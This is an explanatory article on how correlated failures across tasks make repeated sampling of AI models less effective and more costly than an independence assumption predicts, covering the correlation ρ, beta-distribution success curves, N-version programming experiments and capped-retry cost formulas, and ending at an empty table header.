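# Correlated failures in repeated sampling and the expected cost of regenerating AI outputs

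## How regeneration works and what the independence assumption says

Regeneration means asking a generative AI model for a new output after a person or a program has rejected the last one. Programmers regenerate code that fails its tests, and designers regenerate images that don't fit the brief. This works because the same request can produce a different output each time, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. How much it helps depends on how the failures are related. If they were independent, like coin tosses, a few attempts would complete most tasks. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly on the same tasks, so further attempts cost as much as earlier ones but complete far fewer tasks.

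*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) brought repeated sampling to prominence by drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem from language models on mathematics and programming tasks. AlphaCode, an earlier system for competitive programming, had already gained from sampling up to a million programs per problem. Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, kept rising with the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The paper also showed that repeated sampling could save money. Five attempts per issue with the cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet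 solved 26.7% for $51.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a software team wants a model to fix a bug. A control program sends the model the bug report and a clean copy of the code. The model writes a patch, a set of edits to that code. The program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. The tests are the checker, meaning whatever automatically accepts or rejects an output. If every test passes, the program accepts the patch and the team merges it. If any test fails, the program deletes the patch, restores the clean copy and sends the original prompt again.

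The model will fail to fix some bugs however many attempts it gets, so teams set a cap on the number of attempts per task, including the first. When the attempts run out, the team either abandons the bug or hands it to a developer. The team can also involve a person earlier, for instance by having a developer read each patch that passes the tests.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, analyses this policy for coding agents. An agent is a model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, so one attempt is a whole working session and may take hundreds of model outputs. Huang's policy resets both the prompt and the workspace after a failure, so the model sees nothing of the failed session and each new attempt is a fresh retry.

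Attempts can also run in parallel. In *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, the software starts several attempts at one problem together and cancels the rest once a proof checker accepts a proof. This saves waiting time but can use compute on attempts that a one-at-a-time loop would never have started.

### Why two attempts differ, and what stays the same

A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random from that distribution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines temperature as the parameter that controls the randomness of these predictions. If the model gives token i a score z_i, the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. For example, if token A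 has probability 0.3 and token B has probability 0.2 at T = 1, A is 1.5 times as likely as B. Lowering T to 0.5 squares that ratio to 2.25, and as T approaches zero, the software draws the most probable token nearly every time.

Another setting, top-P, removes unlikely tokens from the draw. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A top-P value of 0.5 leaves A and B as candidates and excludes C. Since every token depends on the ones before it, one different draw near the start can change the rest of the patch. One attempt might fix a crash by rejecting empty input, and another by changing the function that supplied it.

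Developers often cannot adjust this randomness. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts temperature and top-P settings only when its reasoning effort is "none", and otherwise returns an error. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's release notes. Even where a temperature of zero is available, it does not guarantee identical outputs. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Ruby library that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

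Most of what determines success stays fixed from one attempt to the next, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the ambiguities in the prompt, and the gaps in the tests. Brown and colleagues used an identical prompt and identical settings for all attempts at a problem and relied on temperature alone for variety. Eight models in the Pythia family solved none of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data held too little code. On mathematics problems, by contrast, one small Pythia model's coverage rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, so repeated sampling can uncover correct answers that a model produces only rarely.

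### Failures that the checker sees and failures that it misses

Only a failure that the checker detects leads to another attempt. When a patch breaks a test, the team loses some money and a little time, and the loop continues. If a patch contains a mistake that no test covers, the program accepts the patch, counts a success and ends the loop. This is called a false acceptance, and the loss it causes may appear only after the merge.

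How much a checker misses depends on what it examines. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models produce random samples, uses a very narrow checker. Its software discards outputs that are malformed, empty, refusals or outside the permitted range, then sends the same prompt again, up to five times. A well-formed value within the range passes even if the model drew it from the wrong distribution. In one of the benchmark's categories, the small model Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls, while GPT-5.4 needed none. These figures measure how reliably the models produce well-formed outputs.

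In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) contrast proof checkers with less reliable ways of checking outputs. A proof that passes such a checker is certain to be correct. Unit tests, which run small parts of a program on chosen inputs, and language models acting as judges can both accept incorrect outputs.

Checkers also reject good work. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky test suites, which gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. A wrongful rejection usually leads to one more attempt, but if the tests accept only one of several valid outputs, correct solutions may keep failing until the model produces the expected one.

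### What the loop can cost

Regeneration involves five quantities. The team pays the first two on every attempt, and the other three depend on how the task ends.

- The cost of an attempt. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, multiply the average number of tokens in the prompt and the output by the current token prices, then add charges such as calls to outside services. At the prices in Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, an attempt that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs $1.00. Theorem proving can cost far more. In *h1*, groups of ten attempts at Erdős problem 152 yielded an accepted proof 87.5% of the time at an average of $483 per group, counting the groups that failed.
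- The cost of a check. Running tests takes computer time, and a human check takes wages. Chan and Allen (2026), in *HYPE-EDIT-1*, a benchmark of image editing from a company with its own model in the comparison, assume 20 seconds of inspection at $50 an hour. That comes to about $0.28 per image, more than any of the seven models charged to generate one ($0.03 to $0.17).
- The loss from accepting a wrong output. Stroebl and colleagues express it relative to the benefit of a correct output and try ratios from 0 to 8. They expect high ratios in security-sensitive software, where a bug can become a vulnerability that attackers exploit.
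- The cost of human review, in which a person checks, corrects or completes the task. Erol and colleagues estimate the price of a qualified expert for each problem and assume that the expert is almost always right.
- The value lost by giving up. Huang assigns every completed task a value V, so a task that the team abandons forfeits V after the team has already paid for all the failed attempts.

### The independence baseline

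The simplest estimate of what regeneration achieves rests on two assumptions: every attempt at a task has the same success rate p, and the result of one attempt carries no information about the result of another. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5, the probability of at least one success is 0.5 after one attempt, 0.75 after two, 0.875 after three and 0.9375 after four. These are the chances of getting a correct output only if the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker is imperfect and p is the rate at which outputs pass, the formula gives the chance that at least one output passes, whether or not it is correct.

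The expected number of attempts follows from the same assumptions. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − p, and the third only if both fail, with probability (1 − p)^2. The sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)^2 + … equals 1/p, or two attempts on average at p = 0.5. Erol and colleagues use this result to calculate the expected cost of a correct answer as C/p, where C is the cost of one attempt, and they state that the result assumes independent trials. The expected cost is infinite when p is zero. If attempts are capped at K, the expected number is (1 − (1 − p)^K)/p, which is 1.875 at p = 0.5 and a cap of four. Chan and Allen apply the capped formula to each of their image-editing tasks, and they list the independence assumption as a limitation because it may not hold in real use.

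These formulas describe a single task, but users usually know only the average success rate over many tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem i its own success rate p_i and calculates the expected share of problems solved within k attempts as the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all problems. Averaging the success rates first and putting that number into the formula gives the exact result for one attempt, but it can be badly wrong for two or more.

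If half the tasks in a collection have a success rate of 0.9 and half have a success rate of 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the results of first attempts look just like those from a collection where every task has a rate of 0.5. Huang uses the same pair of collections. Even if attempts at each task are independent, four attempts per task complete 1 − ½(0.1^4 + 0.9^4), or about 67%, of the mixed collection.

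| Attempts allowed | Every task at 0.5 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 67.2% |

To complete 90% of the tasks, the uniform collection needs a cap of four and the mixed one needs a cap of sixteen.

Gaps of this size also appear in measured results. Huang used four recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, with GPT-5 on each of 500 software tasks. A single attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks on average. Putting that average into the formula predicts that 97.4% would be completed within four attempts, but at least one of the four runs succeeded on only 70.0%. For the image model Seedream 4.5, which passed 34.4% of the time, the same calculation predicts 81.5% within four attempts, while Chan and Allen obtain 59.9% by using each task's own pass rate. The gap is larger in the 2024 results on SWE-bench Lite. An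 average success rate of 15.9% would imply that more than 99% of issues are solved after 27 attempts, but Brown and colleagues reached 56% after 250.

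## What it means for failures of one model to be correlated

A model's failures can be correlated even though a fresh retry carries nothing over from the failed attempt. For example, four runs of OpenHands completed far fewer tasks than the independence formula predicts from the average success rate.

Whether attempts at the same task are independent depends on what the observer knows. If the observer knows that the task has a success rate of 0.1, the next attempt has a 0.1 chance of success whatever happened before. An observer who doesn't know the rate learns from a failure that the task is probably hard, which makes another failure more likely from their point of view, even though the first attempt doesn't affect the second. Statisticians call this conditional independence because the attempts are independent given the task's success rate, though they are correlated for anyone who doesn't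 know it.

### Updating after a failure

In the running example, half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Call them easy and hard. A team picks a task at random without knowing which kind it is, so the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. If it fails, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the task is easy. Easy tasks fail 10% of the time and hard ones 90% of the time, so

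P(easy | one failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

The second attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. After a second failure the calculation uses the squares of the failure rates:

P(easy | two failures) = (0.5 × 0.1²) / (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.012.

After two failures, the third attempt has a 0.11 chance of success, and after three failures, the fourth has a 0.101 chance. The chance never drops below 0.1, the success rate for hard tasks. If every task in the collection had a success rate of 0.5, the chance would stay at 0.5 no matter how many attempts had failed.

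### Exchangeable attempts and the definition of ρ

Attempts are exchangeable if the order of their outcomes doesn't affect the probability. A success followed by two failures is then as likely as two failures followed by a success. Fresh retries meet this condition as long as the model, prompt and settings stay the same. Informed retries generally don't, because the second attempt is generated with the first in context.

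In their preprint *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use exchangeability to treat repeated sampling as a survey statistician would treat several people from one household. They rely on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that covers any exchangeable series of successes and failures that could continue indefinitely. Such a series behaves as if a hidden success rate θ were first drawn at random and each attempt then succeeded independently with probability θ. Here θ is the task's success rate p, treated as an unknown quantity that varies over the collection, and its mean, s, is the average success rate.

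The failure correlation ρ follows from this picture in a few steps. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Given θ, two attempts at the same task both succeed with probability θ², so over the whole collection they both succeed with probability E[θ²], where E denotes the average over tasks. Independence would make that probability s². The difference, E[θ²] − s², is the variance of θ, and it is also the covariance of the two outcomes. A single outcome has variance s(1 − s). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

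ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)).

In the running example, θ is always 0.4 from its mean of 0.5, so its variance is 0.16 and ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Two attempts at the same task both succeed 41% of the time, both fail 41% of the time, and disagree 18% of the time. Independent attempts with a success rate of 0.5 would disagree half the time. The correlation is the same for failures as for successes, since each is 1 minus the other.

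ρ ranges from 0, when every task has the same success rate, to 1, when the model always succeeds on some tasks and never on the rest. It cannot be negative because a variance cannot be negative, but this assumes that the series of attempts can continue indefinitely. If a model guesses among four options and the software removes each wrong guess, the series must end after four guesses, and a first failure raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/3. Fresh retries remove no options, so a failure never makes success on the next attempt more likely.

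The definition also gives a quick way to judge a second attempt. A failure followed by a success has probability E[θ(1 − θ)], which equals s(1 − s)(1 − ρ). Dividing by the probability of the first failure, 1 − s, leaves

P(success | one failure) = s(1 − ρ).

For the running example that is 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, as before. The formula holds for any distribution of success rates. After two or more failures, s and ρ are not enough to calculate the answer, which depends on the whole distribution of θ.

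### Three things that go by the name of correlation

In the running example, tasks vary in difficulty. Attempts at the same task share its difficulty, which is the only reason their outcomes are correlated.

Run-to-run dependence is different. It arises when the success rate of one task changes from session to session. If a coding agent needs a package server and the server is down for an hour, every attempt in that hour fails, including attempts at easy tasks. Waiting until the next day would help, whereas waiting does nothing for a task that is simply hard. Bay and Yearick write ρ_b for the correlation that comes from differences between tasks and ρ_w for the dependence that remains within a task. The total is

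ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w.

People also call errors correlated when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Suppose a model answers each of two arithmetic questions correctly 30% of the time. On one question its wrong answers are spread over dozens of numbers, and on the other every wrong answer is 42. Both questions have θ = 0.3, so they contribute identically to ρ, which depends only on whether attempts are right or wrong. The repeated 42 matters a lot to someone who compares answers or takes a vote, but it doesn't change how many attempts it takes to get an answer that a perfect checker accepts.

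### How large the correlations are

To estimate the between-task part, Bay and Yearick reanalysed the logs that Brown and colleagues released, which contain 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The estimates of ρ_b ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. The attempts were independent draws by design, so the logs could not be used to measure run-to-run dependence.

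To test whether a problem's success rate varied between sessions by more than chance would produce, Bay and Yearick used a log of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. They estimated ρ_w at 0.0007. For a problem with a success rate of 0.5, this corresponds to shifts of about 1.3 percentage points between sessions. Nearly all of the log's total correlation of 0.40 was therefore due to differences in difficulty between problems.

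That result supports the assumption of independence given the task, but only for one small model that writes text under fixed settings. A whole session can go wrong in more ways when an agent uses websites or other outside services, and the log includes no such sessions.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) from the search company You.com measured the same coefficient for models newer than Llama 3, which dates from 2024. They used GAIA, whose questions require several steps and tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require a model to combine information from several documents. In most cases they ran each question 64 times. The values for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lie between 0.50 and 0.77, so the correlation did not disappear as models improved. However, the researchers counted any run longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so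 if a service was slow during most of the runs on one question, that question would look hard in their data.

The table gives a selection of results. The Llama figures are from Bay and Yearick, and the others are from Mustahsan and colleagues. The last column is calculated as s(1 − ρ).

| Model and tasks | Average success rate | ρ | Chance of success after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 0.47 | 41% |
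| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 0.41 | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 27% | 0.48 | 14% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 48% | 0.61 | 19% |
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 5% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA Level 3 | 44% | 0.63 | 16% |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA Level 1 | 62% | 0.77 | 14% |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 77% | 0.50 | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with search, FRAMES | 66% | 0.69 | 21% |

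GPT-5 succeeds more often on Level 1 of GAIA, the easiest level, than on Level 3. But after a failure, a second attempt at the same question is slightly less likely to succeed on Level 1 than on Level 3, because GPT-5 fails more consistently on the same questions in Level 1.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high coefficient as a good sign and label values above 0.75 "good reliability". A high coefficient is useful to someone evaluating a model, because the result of one run is then a good predictor of the next. But someone paying for retries wants a low one, because another attempt won't fix a predictable failure.

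### The success curve

In terms of θ, the share of tasks solved within n attempts is

1 − E[(1 − θ)^n].

The independence formula uses the average rate s in place of θ. After two attempts, the share of tasks still unsolved is the average of (1 − θ)², which equals (1 − s)² + Var(θ). The formula gives only (1 − s)², so it underestimates this share by the variance of θ. In the running example, the actual share is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

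Jensen's inequality extends the result to any number of attempts. It states that the average of a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, is at least as large as the function of the average. The function (1 − θ)^n is convex, so

E[(1 − θ)^n] ≥ (1 − s)^n.

The true success curve therefore lies at or below the independence curve. The two are equal at one attempt, and beyond that only when ρ = 0. Bay and Yearick add that spreading the success rates further apart while keeping their average fixed can only lower the true curve.

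Iyengar (2026) calculates the gap for Llama-3-8B on 128 MATH problems in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a single-author preprint from Microsoft Research India. The model's average success rate is 27%. If every problem had that rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but using each problem's measured rate gives 61%. Iyengar traces the shortfall to 44 problems that the model almost never solves.

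Brown and colleagues found that the same model's coverage on these problems rises to 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000, which leaves two problems unsolved. The model eventually solves most of the 44 problems on which it almost always fails, but only after far more attempts than the average success rate would suggest.

### Why the curve flattens

In the running example, the flattening is temporary. After a few attempts the easy tasks are done, and each further attempt reduces the share of unsolved tasks by 10%. Real collections contain tasks at every level of difficulty, including many with success rates close to zero. A common model of the tasks' success rates is the beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is s = α/(α + β), and Bay and Yearick show that the correlation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). After n failures in a row, the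 chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + n), which falls towards zero as n grows.

For a large number of attempts n, the share of tasks left unsolved, or miss rate, follows a power law and is proportional to n^(−α). If attempts were independent and all tasks had the same success rate, each halving of the miss rate would take the same number of extra attempts. Under the power law, each halving requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^(1/α).

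The running example has s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.64, as does a beta distribution with α = β = 0.28. The table compares the share of tasks solved for both.

| Attempts | Every task at 0.5 | Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | Beta with the same s and ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| 16 | 99.998% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.999% | 86.5% |

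After four attempts at each task, the two mixed collections have almost the same share of tasks solved. After a hundred, one has nearly all its tasks solved, while the other still has more than an eighth unsolved. Each further halving of that unsolved share takes nearly twelve times as many attempts. So s and ρ together predict the benefit of a second attempt exactly, but they are of little use for predicting the benefit of the hundredth.

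The miss rate after a hundred attempts depends on how many tasks have success rates near zero. Iyengar proves this without assuming that success rates across the whole collection follow a beta distribution. If the density of success rates behaves like θ^(α−1) close to zero, the miss rate after n attempts falls as n^(−α), whatever the rest of the distribution.

The MATH data give a rough test of the beta model. With Bay and Yearick's values for Llama-3-8B, s = 0.27 and ρ = 0.48, the beta model predicts that ten attempts solve 59% of problems, 100 solve 79%, and 10,000 solve 94%. The measured figures are 61%, 82.9% and 98.4%. All three predictions are too low, but the one for ten attempts is off by about 2 points, compared with 35 for the independence formula.

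Some tasks may have a success rate of exactly zero. If they make up a share π₀ of the collection, the success curve levels off at 1 − π₀, however many samples are drawn. Changing the hard tasks' success rate in the running example from 0.1 to zero would cap completion at 50%. A single failure would then raise the probability that a task has a zero success rate from 50% to 91%, and a second would raise it to 99%.

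Repeated failure alone cannot show that a model's success rate on a task is zero. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the model has a 90% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. A team that caps attempts at five or ten can ignore the difference between a rate this low and zero, since in either case every attempt will almost certainly fail.

### What a value of ρ does not tell

A model whose failures have a low correlation can still perform badly. Suppose a model has a success rate of 1% on every task. Then ρ is zero, the independence formula is exactly right, and four attempts solve 3.9% of the tasks, while solving half takes 69 attempts. The model's only advantage is that its seventieth attempt is as likely to succeed as its first. GPT-4o's results on Level 3 of GAIA are fairly close to this case, with the lowest correlation and by far the lowest success rate in the table of measurements.

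ρ also depends on which tasks are chosen. If a team takes only the easy tasks from the running example, every task has a rate of 0.9 and ρ drops from 0.64 to zero. The same happens if it takes only the hard ones. The model is unchanged in both cases, but the tasks no longer differ in difficulty, so a failure on one attempt no longer helps predict whether another attempt at the same task will fail.

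Widening a pool of tasks can raise ρ. Llama-3-8B has a ρ of 0.47 on GSM8K and 0.48 on MATH, but its average success rates are 77% and 27%. Mixing the two sets in equal parts would add that difference to the variance of θ and give a ρ of about 0.61. A ρ measured on a public benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to a company's own tasks, which may be more alike or more varied.

Retrying also changes the pool of tasks. In the running example, 90% of the tasks that remain after one failed attempt are hard, and ρ for those remaining tasks is 0.39. After two failures, ρ is 0.08, so further attempts are nearly independent, with a success rate close to 0.1. As the remaining tasks become more alike, we learn less from each further failure.

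### The precedent in software engineering

Engineers met the same problem decades earlier in human-written software. N-version programming is a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

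Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

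The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic for the difference was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

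Shared mistakes accounted for some of these joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer with rounded numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student overlooked the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities made the same errors. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

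Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one application and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and that it did not show that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical account of such results in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs fail on input x. Programs by two independently chosen programmers both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this probability equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ(x).

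This is the calculation behind ρ, with the input in place of the task and the program picked from the population in place of the attempt. Eckhardt and Lee's θ measures failure instead of success, which leaves the variance unchanged. They proved that versions fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input.

High reliability doesn't imply that failures are independent. Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If 1% of programs fail on each input, two programs picked at random will both fail on one input in 10,000 on average. If instead every program fails on the same 1% of inputs and no others, both will fail on one input in 100, so using a second program doesn't reduce the failure rate.

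In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 48 programs that passed the 200 screening tests were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Because the programs came from many different models, this is evidence that different models tend to fail on the same inputs, but it is not an estimate of ρ for any single model.

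The two teams disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they found came from an ambiguity or other defect in the specification, which earlier use had helped to refine. Ron and colleagues used the same specification and traced most of the agents' errors to parts of it that are especially hard or ambiguous. The difference matters for regeneration because clarifying a prompt can remove ambiguity but not the inherent difficulty of a task.

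## The expected cost of regenerating until an output passes

Suppose a team has 1,000 bugs to fix and a model whose first attempts succeed half the time. At $1 per attempt, the independence formula gives 1/0.5 = 2 attempts per bug, so the team budgets $2,000. If half the bugs have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, as in the running example, regenerating until every bug has a fix will cost about $5,556. The budget is too low because it uses the average success rate, while the cost depends on each bug's own rate. These calculations assume that the checker is always right, so none of the overrun comes from wrong outputs that pass the tests.

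### Averaging rates and averaging costs

A task with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. That is 1.11 for an easy bug and 10 for a hard one, so the average over both halves is 5.56. The hard bugs are half of the collection but take 90% of the attempts. A task picked at random takes E[1/p] attempts on average, but the team budgeted for 1/E[p]. The function 1/p is convex, so by Jensen's inequality E[1/p] is at least 1/E[p], with equality only if every task has the same success rate.

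Tasks with rates near zero have the greatest effect on E[1/p]. If success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, their density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Dividing by p lowers the first exponent by one, which gives the shape of a beta distribution with parameters α − 1 and β. The expected value of 1/p is therefore the ratio of the two distributions' normalising constants:

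E[1/p] = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(α)] × [Γ(α − 1) / Γ(α + β − 1)] = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and the last step uses Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x). The formula holds for α > 1. When α is 1 or less, so many tasks have tiny success rates that the integral diverges and the expected number of attempts is infinite.

Beta(2, 2) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) both have an average success rate of 0.5, but tasks in the first collection need 3 attempts on average, while the second collection has no finite average. Each task in the second collection still succeeds eventually, and half succeed on the first attempt, but the average number of attempts keeps growing as the team raises its cap on attempts. With a cap of 100, the team makes 2.9 attempts per task on the first collection and 11.3 on the second. With a cap of 10,000, it makes 3.0 and 113.

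The failure correlation ρ does not determine whether the expected cost is finite. The running example has a higher ρ than Beta(0.5, 0.5), 0.64 compared with 0.5, but its expected cost is finite because none of its tasks has a pass rate below 0.1. The expected cost for Beta(0.5, 0.5) is infinite.

Measured values of α are well below 1. *More Bang for the Buck* gives 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and 0.12 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite. Those fits used at most 100 and 250 attempts per problem, respectively, which is too few to establish how many tasks have success rates of one in a million. For a real, finite list of tasks, the average number of attempts is finite unless some task has a success rate of zero, but it may depend almost entirely on the hardest task. If one task in a list of 500 has a success rate of 1 in 100,000,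 that task alone adds 200 attempts to the average.

Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by including a human expert among the options. For each problem, they take the lowest of the expert's fee and each available model's C/p, then average these minimums over all problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average was $15.33 per problem when the only options were Llama-3.1-8B and the expert, and $2.03 with o3-mini instead of Llama. The calculation assumes that someone already knows which option is cheapest for each problem, but a team facing a new task does not know this.

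### What a cap changes

With a cap of K attempts, some tasks remain unfinished and the expected cost is always finite. Let c be the cost of one attempt. As before, the share of tasks completed is

Q(K) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^K],

and the average spending per task, including tasks that never succeed, is

B(K) = c × E[1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(K−1)].

The sum in the second formula is the expected number of attempts under the cap. The cost per completion is B(K)/Q(K). The marginal cost per completion of attempt r is the extra spending it brings divided by the extra completions:

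M_r = [B(r) − B(r − 1)] / [Q(r) − Q(r − 1)].

In the running example, a second attempt is needed on half of the tasks and adds 0.5c to the average cost per task. It completes another 9% of all tasks, so each of those completions costs 0.5c/0.09, or about 5.6c.

| Cap | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completion | Marginal cost per completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.00c | 2.00c | 2.0c |
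| 2 | 59.0% | 1.50c | 2.54c | 5.6c |
| 3 | 63.5% | 1.91c | 3.01c | 9.1c |
| 4 | 67.2% | 2.28c | 3.39c | 9.9c |

If every task had a success rate of 0.5, all the entries in the last two columns would be 2c. Allowing a second attempt would still raise spending to 1.5c per task, but would raise completion to 75%. With mixed tasks, the cost per completion rises towards 5.56c as the cap grows, and the marginal cost approaches 10c, the expected cost of completing a hard task.

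If the first attempt fails, the second succeeds with probability s(1 − ρ), where s is the average success rate and ρ is the failure correlation. The marginal cost of the second attempt is therefore M_2 = c/[s(1 − ρ)].

### Why the cost rises for any mix of tasks

Huang proves that the pattern in the table is general. The proof assumes that each task's success rate stays the same across attempts, that attempts are independent given that rate, and that every attempt costs the same. It also assumes that the checker returns its result before the next attempt begins.

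Write G for the expected number of attempts on a task with success rate p under a cap of K. It equals (1 − (1 − p)^K)/p, so pG is the chance that the task succeeds within the cap. Completion is therefore Q(K) = E[pG], and spending is B(K) = cE[G]. Let R(K) be the cost per completion under a cap of K divided by the cost per completion with a single attempt, which is c/E[p]. Then

R(K) = E[p]E[G] / E[pG].

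By the definition of covariance, E[p]E[G] = E[pG] − Cov(p, G), so

R(K) = 1 − Cov(p, G)/Q(K).

With a cap of two or more, tasks with higher success rates need fewer attempts, so the covariance is negative, or zero if all tasks have the same rate. The cost per completion is therefore never lower than with a single attempt. In the running example with a cap of four, G is 1.111 for easy tasks and 3.439 for hard ones. The covariance is −0.466, and R(4) = 1 + 0.466/0.672 = 1.69, which matches the rise from 2.00c to 3.39c.

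For a cap of two, G is simply 2 − p, and its covariance with p is minus the variance of p. This gives

R(2) = 1 + Var(p)/Q(2).

With a variance of 0.16 and completion of 0.59, the ratio is 1.27. The variance that makes failures correlated also determines how much a second attempt raises the average cost.

The proof that marginal cost never falls looks at the tasks still unfinished before attempt r. Let μ_r be their average success rate and Var_r the variance of their rates. An attempt on one of them costs c and succeeds with probability μ_r, so M_r = c/μ_r. A task with rate p survives the attempt with probability 1 − p, so the average among the survivors is

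μ_(r+1) = E_r[p(1 − p)] / E_r[1 − p] = μ_r − Var_r/(1 − μ_r),

where E_r averages over the tasks that reached attempt r. A variance cannot be negative, so μ can only fall or stay the same, and M_r can only rise or stay the same. It stays the same only when all the remaining tasks have equal rates. In the running example, the first step is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18.

### The cost in recorded runs

Huang measured these costs by replaying existing benchmark runs. Suppose a task has four recorded runs, one of them successful. Huang takes every order in which the four runs could have occurred, stops each sequence at the successful run or at the cap, and adds up the recorded costs to that point. With a cap of four, the success comes first, second, third or fourth equally often, so the task takes 2.5 attempts on average. Huang averages these totals over all orders and then over all tasks. Using each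 run's recorded cost avoids assuming that all attempts cost the same.

The most detailed results are for OpenHands with GPT-5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues that human reviewers have checked for solvability. The runs and their costs come from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai et al., 2026).

| Cap | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completion | Marginal cost per completion |
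|---|---|---|---|---|
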